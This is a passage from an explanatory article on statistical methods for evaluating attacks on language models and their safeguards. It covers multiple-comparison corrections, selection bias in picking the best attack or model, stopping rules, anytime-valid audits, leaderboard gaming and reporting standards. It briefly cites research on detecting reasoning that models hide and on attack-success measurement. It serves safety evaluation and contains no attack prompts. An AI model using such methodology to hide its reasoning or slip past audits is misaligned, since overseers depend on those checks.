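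None of these methods can correct p-values that are wrong. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), a study of auditing methods for language models, plants known effects in test data and checks which cells each method flags. Holm flagged almost the same cells as Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the cells with planted effects, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct. Some loss of precision is expected because its standard is looser, but a loss well beyond 5% would suggest that the underlying p-values were too small.

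The study also includes datasets with no planted effects, and two alternative methods produced a false positive every time on these. A safety team can run the same check by testing the model twice without the safeguard and comparing the two runs. If far more than three of the 60 cells are significant, something is wrong with the tests or the data.

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for reasoning that models do not write out, the Holm correction worked as intended. Seven of the 16 cells were significant before correction and six after it. The cell that lost significance was a negative control, where the researchers expected no effect. As the paper notes, a non-significant result after correction doesn't prove that an effect is zero.

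### The cost in missed differences

With 20 trials per condition in each cell and a threshold of 0.05/60, or 0.00083, when no attacks succeed with the safeguard, at least 10 of 20 must succeed without it for the difference to be significant. Nine of 20 gives p = 0.0012, which is above the threshold. Without correction, 5 of 20 would be enough. These figures are for Fisher's exact test, with separate requests in each condition. If both conditions use the same 20 requests, the difference is significant under McNemar's exact test only with at least 12 successes without the safeguard and 0 with it.

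So a safeguard can completely fix a serious weakness without the test detecting it. The table shows the chance of a significant result when the true success rate falls to zero.

| True success rate without the safeguard | Detected at 0.05 | Detected at 0.05/60 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 5% |
| 50% | 99% | 59% |

More trials can make up for the stricter threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics* calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs of models multiplies the necessary sample by about 2.11. For 60 tests and an 80% chance of detection, the factor is about 2.2. To detect a fall from 10% to 3%, the team would need roughly 190 trials per condition without correction and 425 with it, so 20 trials were far too few even without the correction.

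Among the 40 pairs in *Resolution Diagnostics*, the correction had the most effect on those separated by 2 to 5 points, where it raised the number undecided from four to six out of ten. Pairs within 2 points of each other were undecided with or without it, and 16 of the 17 pairs separated by 5 to 15 points stayed decided.

When tests are strongly correlated, Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than they need to be. Eight models and five prompts make 40 combinations, and comparing every pair takes 780 tests, all on the same items. For such families of tests, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method only when there are at least 30 items. The method uses the correlations in the data to set less strict thresholds.

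### Comparing many language models

Mandujano Reyes's study, published in August 2026, also applied these methods to real results from six small open models. The models had answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and the best and worst scores were only 5.3 points apart. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction.

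A mixed-effects model, which estimates variation between questions and subjects along with the differences between language models, confirmed only two of the three differences. The remaining pair had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cut-off of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes takes this as a sign of how sensitive a borderline ranking can be. The difference between 0.0034 and 0.0033 is meaningless in practice. Reporting the gap between the two models with an interval would be more informative than labelling it significant or not significant.

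The study also reports a mistake in the first version of its mixed model, which accounted for subjects but not for individual questions and so ignored the fact that all six models had answered the same questions. The standard error for a difference was 1.57 points in that version and 1.30 in the corrected one, a loss of precision equivalent to throwing away almost a third of the questions.

Mandujano Reyes recommends first running one overall test of whether the models differ at all, then, if the result is significant, running corrected tests of each pair. The correction is essential because, as Zhang explains, the overall test protects against false positives only when none of the models truly differ. If one model is clearly worse than the rest, the overall test will nearly always be significant, and uncorrected tests of the other pairs will still carry their usual false-positive risk.

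For data with only two outcomes, such as right and wrong, Mandujano Reyes suggests checking the overall result with the Friedman test, a rank-based method. The test agreed with the overall result on these data. The check matters more for attack success rates near zero, because they are much further from the assumptions of a linear model than accuracies of 24% to 29%.

### The dispute over adjustment

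Some researchers prefer not to adjust. The data in a cell are the same whether the team tested one cell or 60, and it seems odd that evidence about fraud requests should weaken because someone also tested chemistry requests. Researchers can instead report every result and remind the reader that about one in 20 tests will be significant by chance. This works only if the report includes every test. In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) consider such an informal reminder at least as helpful as a Bonferroni correction in some settings.

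Their own, more fundamental objection is that two groups probably never have exactly the same true rate, so there is little point in guarding against false claims of a difference. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong or badly misjudging its size. The objection is persuasive for school test scores, their main subject, but less so for safeguards, because a filter that screens only chemistry requests may have no effect at all on fraud requests.

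They propose a multilevel model, which treats the true effects in all cells as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. Each cell's estimate moves towards the overall average, and noisy estimates move further. If the raw estimates have standard error $\sigma_y$ and the true effects have standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, the model multiplies the difference between two cells by

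$$\frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

and multiplies the number of standard errors between them by the square root of that factor.

Suppose a safeguard appears to work 30 points better in one category than in another, and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points. The gap is 2.1 times its standard error, which is significant if tested on its own. If the true effects vary between categories with a standard deviation of 5 points, the shrinkage factor is 0.2, and the model shrinks the gap to 6 points, or 0.95 times its new standard error. A classical correction would leave the estimate at 30 points and widen the interval around it.

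Gelman and colleagues tested multilevel modeling on simulated data based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. When the true effects varied little, 7% of the ordinary comparisons between schools were significant, and only 63% of those had the right direction. With the multilevel model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right direction. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of the simulations with the ordinary method and in 5% with the multilevel model, even without a separate correction for multiple comparisons.

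The multilevel model doesn't always reduce the number of findings. For average mathematics scores in US states, where the true differences are large compared with the noise, it supported more comparisons with confidence than a false-discovery correction did. For attack data, a logistic multilevel model also works directly with counts, so analysts don't have to replace zeros before taking log odds.

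A multilevel model has a weakness in safety testing because it pulls outlying estimates toward the average, and the cell furthest from the average may matter most. With the numbers above, it would pull a category whose attack success rate is 40 points above average down to 8 points above. In practice, one such outlier among 20 would raise the estimated variation and so reduce the shrinkage, and a distribution with heavier tails would reduce it further. A report that uses a multilevel model should still show the raw counts.

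In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, the philosopher Mayo defends strict error control. She argues that a claim has little support if the method would easily have produced it even if it were false. She applies this to audits of AI systems and cites work on "fairness hacking", in which someone searches through personal attributes and fairness measures until a system looks fair or unfair, as desired. That work proposes a Bonferroni correction.

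Mayo accepts some searches, such as looking through a whole database for a DNA match, because the crime is known to have happened and the matching method is reliable. Finding a weakness in a model can be similar. If an attack succeeds in most of 50 fresh trials, the weakness is no less real because many earlier attacks failed. But those failures matter for a claim about how often attacks succeed, especially if nobody reports them.

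The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Gelman and colleagues accept that a classical correction may be sensible when true differences are close to zero and many comparisons were possible. Their example is a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, which rested on one of about 20 possible comparisons.

### Missed weaknesses and false alarms

Classical corrections guard against claiming a difference that does not exist. A strict correction is therefore cautious when a developer claims that a safeguard helps, because a false claim would give false reassurance. But it also makes real differences easier to miss, including dangerous ones when the developer is checking whether a new version has become less safe.

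Suppose an update raises attack success from 0% to 30% in one of the 60 cells. With 20 trials per version, an uncorrected test has a 76% chance of detecting the change, while a test with Bonferroni correction has a 5% chance. The developer could then truthfully report "no significant regressions after correction", even though the corrected test had little chance of detecting a regression of this size. Without correction, the developer would get at most about three false alarms on average, which would require some extra testing.

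A sensible plan is therefore to flag every cell with a p-value below 0.05 and retest those cells with new trials. If the team flags six cells, running 100 new trials per version in each would take 1,200 trials, half the original 2,400. The team can then apply Holm to the six new p-values. These have to come from the new trials alone, because the team picked the cells for their unusual results. If one version succeeded in eight of its 100 trials and the other in none, the difference would be significant even at Holm's strictest threshold.

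Zhang recommends familywise control when one false claim could lead to an expensive follow-up or a regulatory decision, and false discovery control when the aim is a reliable list of candidates. Applied to adversarial evaluations, with the asymmetry between missed weaknesses and false alarms in mind, this suggests the following choices:

| Purpose | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Test one claim named in advance | No correction |
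| Announce which cells a safeguard improved | Holm |
| Test a few harms in a fixed order of importance | Each at 0.05, stopping at the first failure |
| List cells for further study | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| Look for new weaknesses | No correction, then a retest with Holm |
| Estimate the rate in every cell | Multilevel model, with raw counts |
| Claim that every cell is below a safety limit | Each at 0.05, and all must pass |

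Testing harms in a fixed order controls the familywise error rate without dividing 0.05 among the tests, because the team tests each harm only if every earlier result was significant. Drug trials use similar plans for their main and secondary outcomes. But if the first result is not significant, testing stops, even if the second would have been highly significant.

The claim that every cell is safe needs no correction either. If one cell is really above the limit, the team will make this claim wrongly only if that cell passes by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%. However, a model that is safe in all 60 cells and has a 90% chance of passing each independent test would pass them all only about 0.2% of the time. To give the model a 90% chance of passing overall, the team would need enough trials to raise its chance of passing in each cell to about 99.8%.

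## Choosing the best result and deciding when to stop

Corrections for multiple comparisons require a list of tests, but many comparisons in an adversarial evaluation never become formal tests. A team tries several attacks, rewords the prompts, changes a setting, compares two judges and reports the most striking number. That number will tend to be more extreme than the true value, even if the team counted every trial correctly.

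### The best of ten equal attacks

Suppose a team runs ten attacks, with 50 independent trials each, and every attack has a true success rate of 5%. Let $F(k)$ be the probability that one attack succeeds at most $k$ times. All ten stay at or below $k$ with probability $F(k)^{10}$, so the best attack's expected number of successes is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{49}\left[1-F(k)^{10}\right] \approx 5.07.$$

The best observed rate therefore averages about 10%, twice the true rate. A confidence interval doesn't solve the problem, because in 32% of such tests the best attack succeeds at least 6 times, which puts its entire 95% Wilson interval above 5%. The best rate would average 14% with a hundred equally effective attacks, and about 6.5% with ten attacks and 500 trials each.

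Choosing the lowest number causes the opposite error, which matters more for safety. If ten models all have a true attack success rate of 5% and each gets 50 trials, the lowest observed rate averages about 1%. In 55% of such comparisons, at least one model shows no successful attacks.

The chance that at least one of the ten attacks breaks a given request is a different quantity, and it is legitimate to report. It is the ASR within ten attempts, with a different attack each time, and here it could be from 5% to 50%, depending on how often the attacks work on the same requests. This is the success rate for an attacker who tries all ten attacks, whereas 5% is the rate for an attacker who uses one attack once, and the 10% is neither rate.

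Real attacks differ in their true rates, so picking the best result can also find an attack that is actually better. If one of the ten had a true rate of 15%, it would have the highest measured rate about four times in five. That measured rate would then overstate the chosen attack's true rate by about 2.4 points on average, instead of 5.

### Fresh trials for the winner

The team can fix this by choosing the attack first, then running new trials of it and reporting only those. With 200 new trials, 10 successes would give a rate of 5% and a Wilson interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. The new trials add 40% to the original 500. The team could instead set aside 200 of the original 500 for this purpose, but it would then have less data for choosing among the attacks and would more often miss the best one.

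Including the old trials would bias the estimate upward. If the team pools the winner's first 50 trials with 50 new ones, the estimate averages about 7.6%, so half the exaggeration remains. If the claim is about requests in general, the new trials should use new requests, because an attack can win by happening to suit the first set.

If a team picks a judge because it gives a striking result, running new trials won't correct the bias from that choice. When judges disagree as widely as the four in Gao's comparison, the same judge would give a similar result on new replies. The team has to choose the judge by checking it against human labels.

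Automated attackers that revise their own prompts choose the best result many times in a row. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures how much this overstates the gain in systems that repeatedly generate new versions, score them and keep the best. After 19 rounds, the gain on the items used for selection was higher than the gain on 300 items not used for selection. The difference was 10.8 points when selection used 16 items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256.

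A milder version of this problem appears when the search uses separate data but the final choice is made on the same data as the reported score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, then scored every shortlisted prompt on a separate pool of questions. Reporting the best prompt's score on that pool gave figures 1 to 3 points above their reference value. They propose freezing the shortlist and repeatedly splitting the pool, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. On mathematics with random search, the best prompt's score correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for their method. However, this comparison favours their method, because the reference value uses the same weighting rule.

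### Selection on leaderboards

When a leaderboard ranks models by score, the top model's position is partly due to luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much by repeatedly drawing a smaller set of tasks from a benchmark, ranking the models on those tasks, and measuring how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. They rescale this excess to account for the smaller sample, then subtract it from the published score.

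The method lowered the top scores on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, with the largest adjustments on the two benchmarks that had only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, two systems shared first place with 79.2%, which the method lowered to 78.3%. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point adjustment.

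To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks and rescored the winners on the other half. The winners' scores were off by 2.38 points on average before the adjustment and by 0.73 after it. Such a correction is useful when nobody can run fresh trials, but Xu and colleagues warn that it may overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise. Halving the exaggeration by enlarging the benchmark instead takes about four times as many tasks.

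The correction covers only the models on the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when developers choose among models before publishing a score. It studied Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by having people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Some developers could test several unreleased versions privately and publish the score of only one. The study found 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period.

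The paper discloses that several members of the team worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site. To measure the advantage, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the findings. It said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024, and that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. They do overlap, so the 17-point gap could easily be noise, but a developer who may publish the higher of two noisy scores gains from that noise. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, so choosing the better of two identical copies would add about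 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 would add about 20.

The larger argument was about a simulation, and the paper reports its results inconsistently. In the main text, testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, but in the summary of findings, testing 10 versions raises it by about 100. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the scores varied. In its own simulation, the effect was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fell towards zero as new votes arrived.

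Much of this disagreement comes from failing to separate gains from finding a better version from gains from finding one with a lucky score. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, separates the two and argues that finding a better version is part of a benchmark's job. The distinction is sound. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while the noise in Cohere's experiment was about 11, so most of such a gain would have to come from real differences between versions. But a version that pleases the site's voters may not be better at anything else, and 11 points of noise can still change the order of closely ranked models.

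The operators promised that if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel, they would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as updated in April 2026, labels any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. This is the remedy of running fresh trials, but it works fully only if the old votes no longer count. If 3,000 old votes were pooled with 2,000 new ones, an 11-point exaggeration would shrink to about 7 points.

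Developers may still test several versions and withdraw unreleased ones, and the site shares those results with them privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every result permanently and to set a public limit on how many versions a developer can test at a time, such as three. For safety tests, publishing the number of attempts is more important than limiting it, because readers otherwise can't tell whether a good score came from testing one version or 27.

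### Stopping at the first success

The decision to stop can bias a result as much as the choice of what to report. Suppose a team attacks a model until an attempt succeeds, on attempt $N$, and reports a success rate of $1/N$. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then $N=n$ has probability $p(1-p)^{n-1}$, and the average reported rate is

$$E\!\left[\frac1N\right]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{p(1-p)^{n-1}}{n}=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}=\frac{-p\ln p}{1-p}.$$

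The last step uses the series $\sum x^n/n=-\ln(1-x)$ with $x=1-p$. For $p=1\%$, the result is $0.01\times4.605/0.99$, or about 4.7%.

A few early successes cause most of the error. About one test in ten ends within the first ten attempts and gives an estimate of at least 10%, and these tests contribute 2.9 of the 4.7 points. The typical estimate is much closer to the true rate, because half of all tests last 69 attempts or more and give an estimate of 1.4% or less.

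A simulation reproduces these averages and the ones for ten equal attacks or models:

```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
rates = rng.binomial(50, 0.05, size=(100_000, 10)) / 50
print(rates.max(axis=1).mean())     # about 0.10
print(rates.min(axis=1).mean())     # about 0.01

attempts = rng.geometric(0.01, size=1_000_000)
print((1 / attempts).mean())        # about 0.047
```

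Averaging $1/N$ over many requests doesn't help, since each value has the same bias. If the requests are equally hard, the team can divide total successes by total attempts. With 100 requests and a true rate of 1%, this gives about 1.01% on average. For a single request, the team can fix the number of attempts beforehand, or continue to the $r$th success and report $(r-1)/(N-1)$, which is unbiased for $r$ of 2 or more. At a true rate of 1%, reaching the fifth success would take 500 attempts on average.

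A team that has already stopped at the first success should report $N$ itself. An interval for the success rate that accounts for this stopping rule is very wide. If the first success came on attempt 20, the 95% interval runs from 0.13% to 17.6%.

### Looking at the data repeatedly

Suppose a safeguard does nothing, and the team calculates a p-value after each tenth of the planned trials and stops as soon as one falls below 0.05. In a large test, the chance of a false positive is about 19% instead of 5%. The p-value fluctuates as data arrive, so each check is another chance to find it below 0.05, and the team stops before further data can raise it again. If the team checked after every trial and could continue forever, it would be certain to find a significant result eventually.

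Drug trials deal with this by planning when to look at the data and using a stricter significance threshold at each look. With five evenly spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Such a plan is hard to follow in an adversarial evaluation, where testers decide after every reply what to try next and whether to continue.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that allows both kinds of decision. A tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the model is safe. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence against the claim.

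Suppose the claim is that safe behaviour survives at least 95% of the time, and the tester suspects a rate of 80%. After each trial, the tester multiplies the stake by the probability of the outcome at 80%, divided by its probability at 95%. A successful attack multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a failed one by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. If the true survival rate is exactly 95%, the average multiplier is

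$$0.05\times4+0.95\times\frac{0.80}{0.95}=1,$$

and if the model is safer than that, the average is below 1. The stake therefore can't grow on average while the claim is true, whatever rule the tester uses to stop. Imagine that every tester stops on reaching 20. Since their average stake is at most 1, no more than one in 20 can get there. In general, the chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Statisticians call the running stake an e-process.

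With these multipliers, the tester can reject the safety claim after 3 successful attacks in 9 trials, 4 in 18 or 5 in 27. If the true survival rate is 80%, rejection takes about 25 trials on average. Being able to stop early means the tester needs more successful attacks to reject the claim. A test fixed at 27 trials from the start would need only 4, rather than 5, for the same 5% error rate.

Zhou and colleagues test the safety claim that the model meets the threshold on *every* subgroup above a minimum size, which they set at 5% of inputs. After each trial, the tester may also switch to a different subgroup, in search of the weakest, and revise the suspected failure rate, as long as each bet uses only earlier results. Because this search may take time, one version divides the initial stake among bets that start at different trials, so that poor early guesses don't use up all of it.

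One test of this approach used a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. An automated tester that didn't know the categories learned to choose the weak ones more often. In simulations on science questions, adaptive testing found planted weaknesses much more often than plans fixed beforehand. A tester who already knew the location of the weakness needed only 15 to 25 observations.

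An adaptive audit concentrates on hard cases, so it can't estimate an average success rate. The guarantee also assumes that the tester draws inputs at random from the chosen subgroup. A carefully written attack prompt isn't a random draw, so several successes with it don't show that the model fails on 5% of ordinary inputs.

Deciding that a model passes the audit requires a separate test. The tester sets a budget of $m$ observations for finding a weakness, and only then starts betting against the claim that the search has found one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of that claim can do better than chance before the budget is used up. A pass is also weak evidence if the tester is poor at finding weaknesses. In their simulations, models with planted weaknesses often passed when the testing plan was fixed beforehand, because such plans rarely found the weaknesses.

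### What a plan can fix in advance

Preregistration means publishing or time-stamping a study's plan before collecting the data. It at first seems poorly suited to adversarial testing, because nobody can list in advance the prompts a skilled attacker will write after seeing the model's replies.

A team can register the procedure without knowing the prompts. The plan can specify the model version, the requests, the judge, the definition of a successful attack, the treatment of blank replies, and the number of attempts per request. It can also set out how the team will choose an attack for confirmation and how many fresh trials it will run. For an e-process, the tester fixes the safety threshold, the error rate, the minimum subgroup size and the budget, but remains free to choose each input. Arena has a simple rule of this kind for released models. Once a test begins, nobody can stop it, and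 the site publishes the score.

A two-stage evaluation is the practical choice for most teams. In the first stage, testers explore freely and record every attack they try. In the second, they freeze the best attack, register a single test of it, and run that test on held-back requests. The first stage can show that a weakness exists, and the second measures how often the attack works. If the developer patches the model between stages, the measured success rate applies to the patched model rather than the one the testers explored.

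Changing the plan is harmless if the results couldn't have influenced the change, as with Mahato's correction for hidden refusals. If researchers change the plan after seeing the success rates, the report should describe the change and include the result under the original plan.

Preregistration doesn't ensure that an attack is strong, since a developer can register a weak test, follow the plan exactly and truthfully report no successes. It also doesn't stop a developer from registering ten tests and publishing only one, unless the register is public and someone checks it against the published results.

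## Writing the report and checking someone else's

In the 200-request example, the team could write that the safeguard "cut attack success from 12% to 3%". Both percentages are correct if blank replies count as failed attacks. But a reader would not learn that 40 replies were blank, so they could not recalculate the result under another rule.

### What to include

A reader needs to know what a percentage measures before judging how precise it is, so a report should give its information in roughly this order:

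1. The quantity claimed, such as the attack success rate of the deployed system, and whether the claim covers only the tested requests or others like them.
2. What counts as one trial, and how many attempts each request got.
3. The number of planned trials in each condition and what happened to them: successes, failures, and unmeasured trials by reason code.
4. The numerator and denominator of every rate.
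5. An interval for each main rate, with its confidence level and method. If several trials share a request, the reader also needs the number of requests.
6. The raw value of any estimate that the team clamped.
7. The judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of human-labelled replies behind each.
8. Every comparison the team made, including those that showed no difference.
9. How the team chose the attack, the judge and the headline result, and what made it stop testing.
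10. A table of individual trials, if it is safe to release.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), addresses the first item. It separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. An attack report can make this distinction with wording such as "12% of these 200 requests" or "12% of requests of this kind".

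The model's settings belong with the second item, including the sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's replies vary. Miller advises against lowering it just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word. At temperature zero it always picks its more likely answer, so a question it used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right. In an attack test, a request that draws a harmful reply 10% of the time could look completely safe for the same reason.

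A report can explain how it handled multiple comparisons briefly. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which compares models' answers with and without search, lists in one sentence the tests covered by its Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It labels the others exploratory and gives their raw p-values. Readers also need to know whether the researchers chose which tests to correct before seeing the p-values.

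For the last item, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a system's outputs and the evaluation code so that others can rescore the outputs by different criteria. In attack tests, the prompts and the successful replies may be too dangerous to publish. Publication also lets future models train on the test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with a NIST centre. The article quotes a Scale executive on the importance of holding the data back so that models have never seen it.

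A table without any text avoids both problems. For each trial, it needs a request number, harm category, condition, attempt number, outcome and reason code, plus any human label. A reader can use it to recalculate the rates, intervals and paired tests, but not to check whether the judge was right.

### The example rewritten

If the team ran one attack, made only this comparison, and has not checked its judge against human labels, an adequate summary could consist of a table and a paragraph.

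| | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Planned trials | 200 | 200 |
| Successful attacks | 24 | 6 |
| Failed attacks | 176 | 154 |
| Not measured (blank reply, cause unknown) | 0 | 40 |
| Success rate among measured trials | 12.0% (24/200) | 3.75% (6/160) |
| 95% Wilson interval for that rate | 8.2% to 17.2% | 1.7% to 7.9% |
| Possible success rate over all 200 requests | 12.0% | 3% to 23% |

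> We tried one attack once on each of 200 requests, first without the safeguard and then with it. With the safeguard, 40 replies came back blank, and we do not know why. On the 160 requests that gave a result both times, attack success fell by 8.1 percentage points, from 11.9% to 3.75% (95% Bonett-Price interval 2.6 to 13.4; exact McNemar test, p = 0.004). Over all 200 requests, the fall would disappear if 18 of the 40 blanks were successful attacks. The interval treats our requests as a random sample of requests of this kind. We have not compared our judge with human labels, so these figures do not allow for its errors. We fixed the number of trials in advance and made no other comparison. A file of individual results, without the text of the requests or replies, accompanies this report.

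A one-sentence summary should still mention the missing results: "Attack success fell from 11.9% to 3.75% on the 160 requests we could measure both without and with the safeguard, and another 40 gave no result with it."

### What existing guidance asks for

Miller's 2024 recommendations are a good starting point. He suggests printing the number of questions next to each score, with the standard error in parentheses below the score, and adding the number of clusters when questions come in groups. To compare two models, he suggests reporting the difference, its standard error, an interval, and the correlation between their scores.

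The correlation between paired results shows how much precision the team gained by using the same requests in both conditions. Across the 160 requests it is 0.23, so the standard error of the fall in attack success is 2.6 percentage points. It would have been 3.0 with different requests in each condition.

Miller also gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a test would usually detect. Given the variation in the 160 pairs, the team had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 7.4 points. When a team finds no significant difference, its report should include this number.

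His paper does not cover missing results or corrections for multiple comparisons. His format also works badly for rare successes, since an attack that never succeeded would appear as "0% (0%)".

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is mainly for people who build benchmarks. It comes from the 2025 paper that found a do-nothing agent scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. Its reporting items include known flaws and their effects, the scores of trivial agents, and measures of statistical significance such as confidence intervals. It has no rule for blank results from a real model.

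NIST announced the initial public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on running benchmarks, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's section on analysis and reporting, in which NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, to consider publishing item-level results as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. NIST treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

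The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further and ask for several runs of each task, with a report of how much the results vary between runs. They also asked for worst-case results and the severity of failures. Reporting severity would help in attack reports, where a yes-or-no verdict counts a vague harmful paragraph the same as a complete set of instructions. They commented on the draft practice by practice but did not mention a rule for missing results or multiple comparisons.

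AI 800-3, the report on statistical models, recommends that evaluators state their assumptions. In it, NIST applied mixed-effects models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and often got narrower intervals for performance on new questions. The narrower intervals depend on assumptions about how difficulty varies between questions. When attacks rarely succeed, most requests have no successes, so evaluators have little data for checking those assumptions.

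In July 2026, evaluation bodies from ten governments jointly published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network asks evaluators to report uncertainty, estimate in advance how many test items they need, keep full logs from both the model and the judge, and sort failures into categories. The guidance does not cover red teaming or the interpretation of results, and it still cites the draft version of AI 800-2.

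The network suggests using 70 to 80% of the items to tune the test and keeping 20 to 30% for the reported result. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they would need changing for attack tests. With 200 requests, 40 to 60 would remain for the final test. Even if no attack succeeded on those, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 7.2% for 40 requests and 4.9% for 60. A team that wants to show a low success rate should keep far more requests for the final test.

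| Guidance | Missing results | Intervals | Multiple comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, 2024 | Nothing | Standard errors, clustered where necessary, and intervals for differences | Nothing |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist, 2025 | Score of a do-nothing agent, but no rule for blanks | Confidence intervals or similar | No rule |
| AI 800-2 draft, as Princeton University describes it | No rule mentioned | Quantified uncertainty | No rule mentioned |
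| AI 800-3, as NIST summarises it | Not mentioned | Different intervals for the tested questions and for new ones | Not mentioned |
| International Network, 2026 | Logs and categories of failure, but no rule for the denominator | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals | Nothing |

A team could do everything in this table and still count the blanks as failures. It would then report a success rate of 3% with the safeguard and a Wilson interval of 1.4% to 6.4%.

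NIST has since released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments due by 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra help a person gets from an AI system.

### What software can automate

The *evalci* library, released in July 2026, does most of the routine calculation. It takes a table with one row per result and columns for the item, model and score, and optionally for the category and repeat number. It can read this table from a spreadsheet file or the output of two common evaluation programs.

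It calculates Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and bootstrap intervals from the table, runs paired tests including McNemar's, and resamples whole groups of items when results are not independent. It can compare every pair of models and apply Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg corrections to all the results. It also estimates the sample size needed and prints a one-line summary with the difference, interval, p-value and number of items. Its developer checked the main routines against an established statistics library or exact calculations.

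The table has no column for why a trial is missing, so the analyst has to deal with the blanks before using the library. If the analyst leaves them out of the example, the summary line shows 160 items, without indicating that the team planned 200. Entering them as zeros brings the count to 200 but hides the fact that 40 were blank. The correction for multiple comparisons covers only the results in the table, so it can't account for attacks that the team tried and left out.

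Some of the library's p-values come from random resampling, which limits how small they can be. In its re-analysis of nine models, five of the eight gaps between neighbours have the same corrected p-value, 0.0036. With 36 comparisons, the correction would give this value if the smallest possible p-value were 1 in 10,000, as it is with 9,999 resamples. The five uncorrected p-values were therefore probably too small for the resampling to measure. In a larger family of tests, this limit could hide a real effect. With 999 resamples and 60 tests, the smallest Holm-corrected p-value would be 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 0.05 level.

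Arawjo's package, evalstats, emphasises intervals for paired differences over p-values and uses default methods chosen by simulation. Some of its "confidence intervals" come from Bayesian methods, so a report should name the method as well as the package.

### Checking someone else's report

A reviewer can do most of the following checks with a calculator. The simple arithmetic comes first because there is no point in debating a p-value calculated from wrong counts.

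| Check | Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Add up successes, failures and unmeasured trials | The sum differs from the planned total | Dropped trials, or replies counted twice |
| Multiply each rate by its denominator | No whole number of successes gives that rate | A different denominator, an average of several rates, or a typing error |
| Look at intervals for rates near zero | Zero width, a negative end, or equal distances either side of the rate | The Wald formula |
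| Count exact zeros | More than chance would produce | Clamping, or blanks stored as failures |
| Look for ratios above 100% and negative corrected rates | None among many results | Clamping |
| Compare unmeasured trials between conditions | Nearly all in one condition | The safeguard, or a change in how the team ran the test |
| Count the results behind the highlighted one | One result from a large grid | Selection |

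The summary "from 12% to 3%" passes the second check, because 12% and 3% of 200 are whole numbers, 24 and 6. It fails the first check, because 6 successes and 154 failures add up to 160 rather than 200, but readers can see this only if the report also gives the number of failures. A reported rate of 3.75% of 200 requests would fail the second check, because that would be 7.5 successes.

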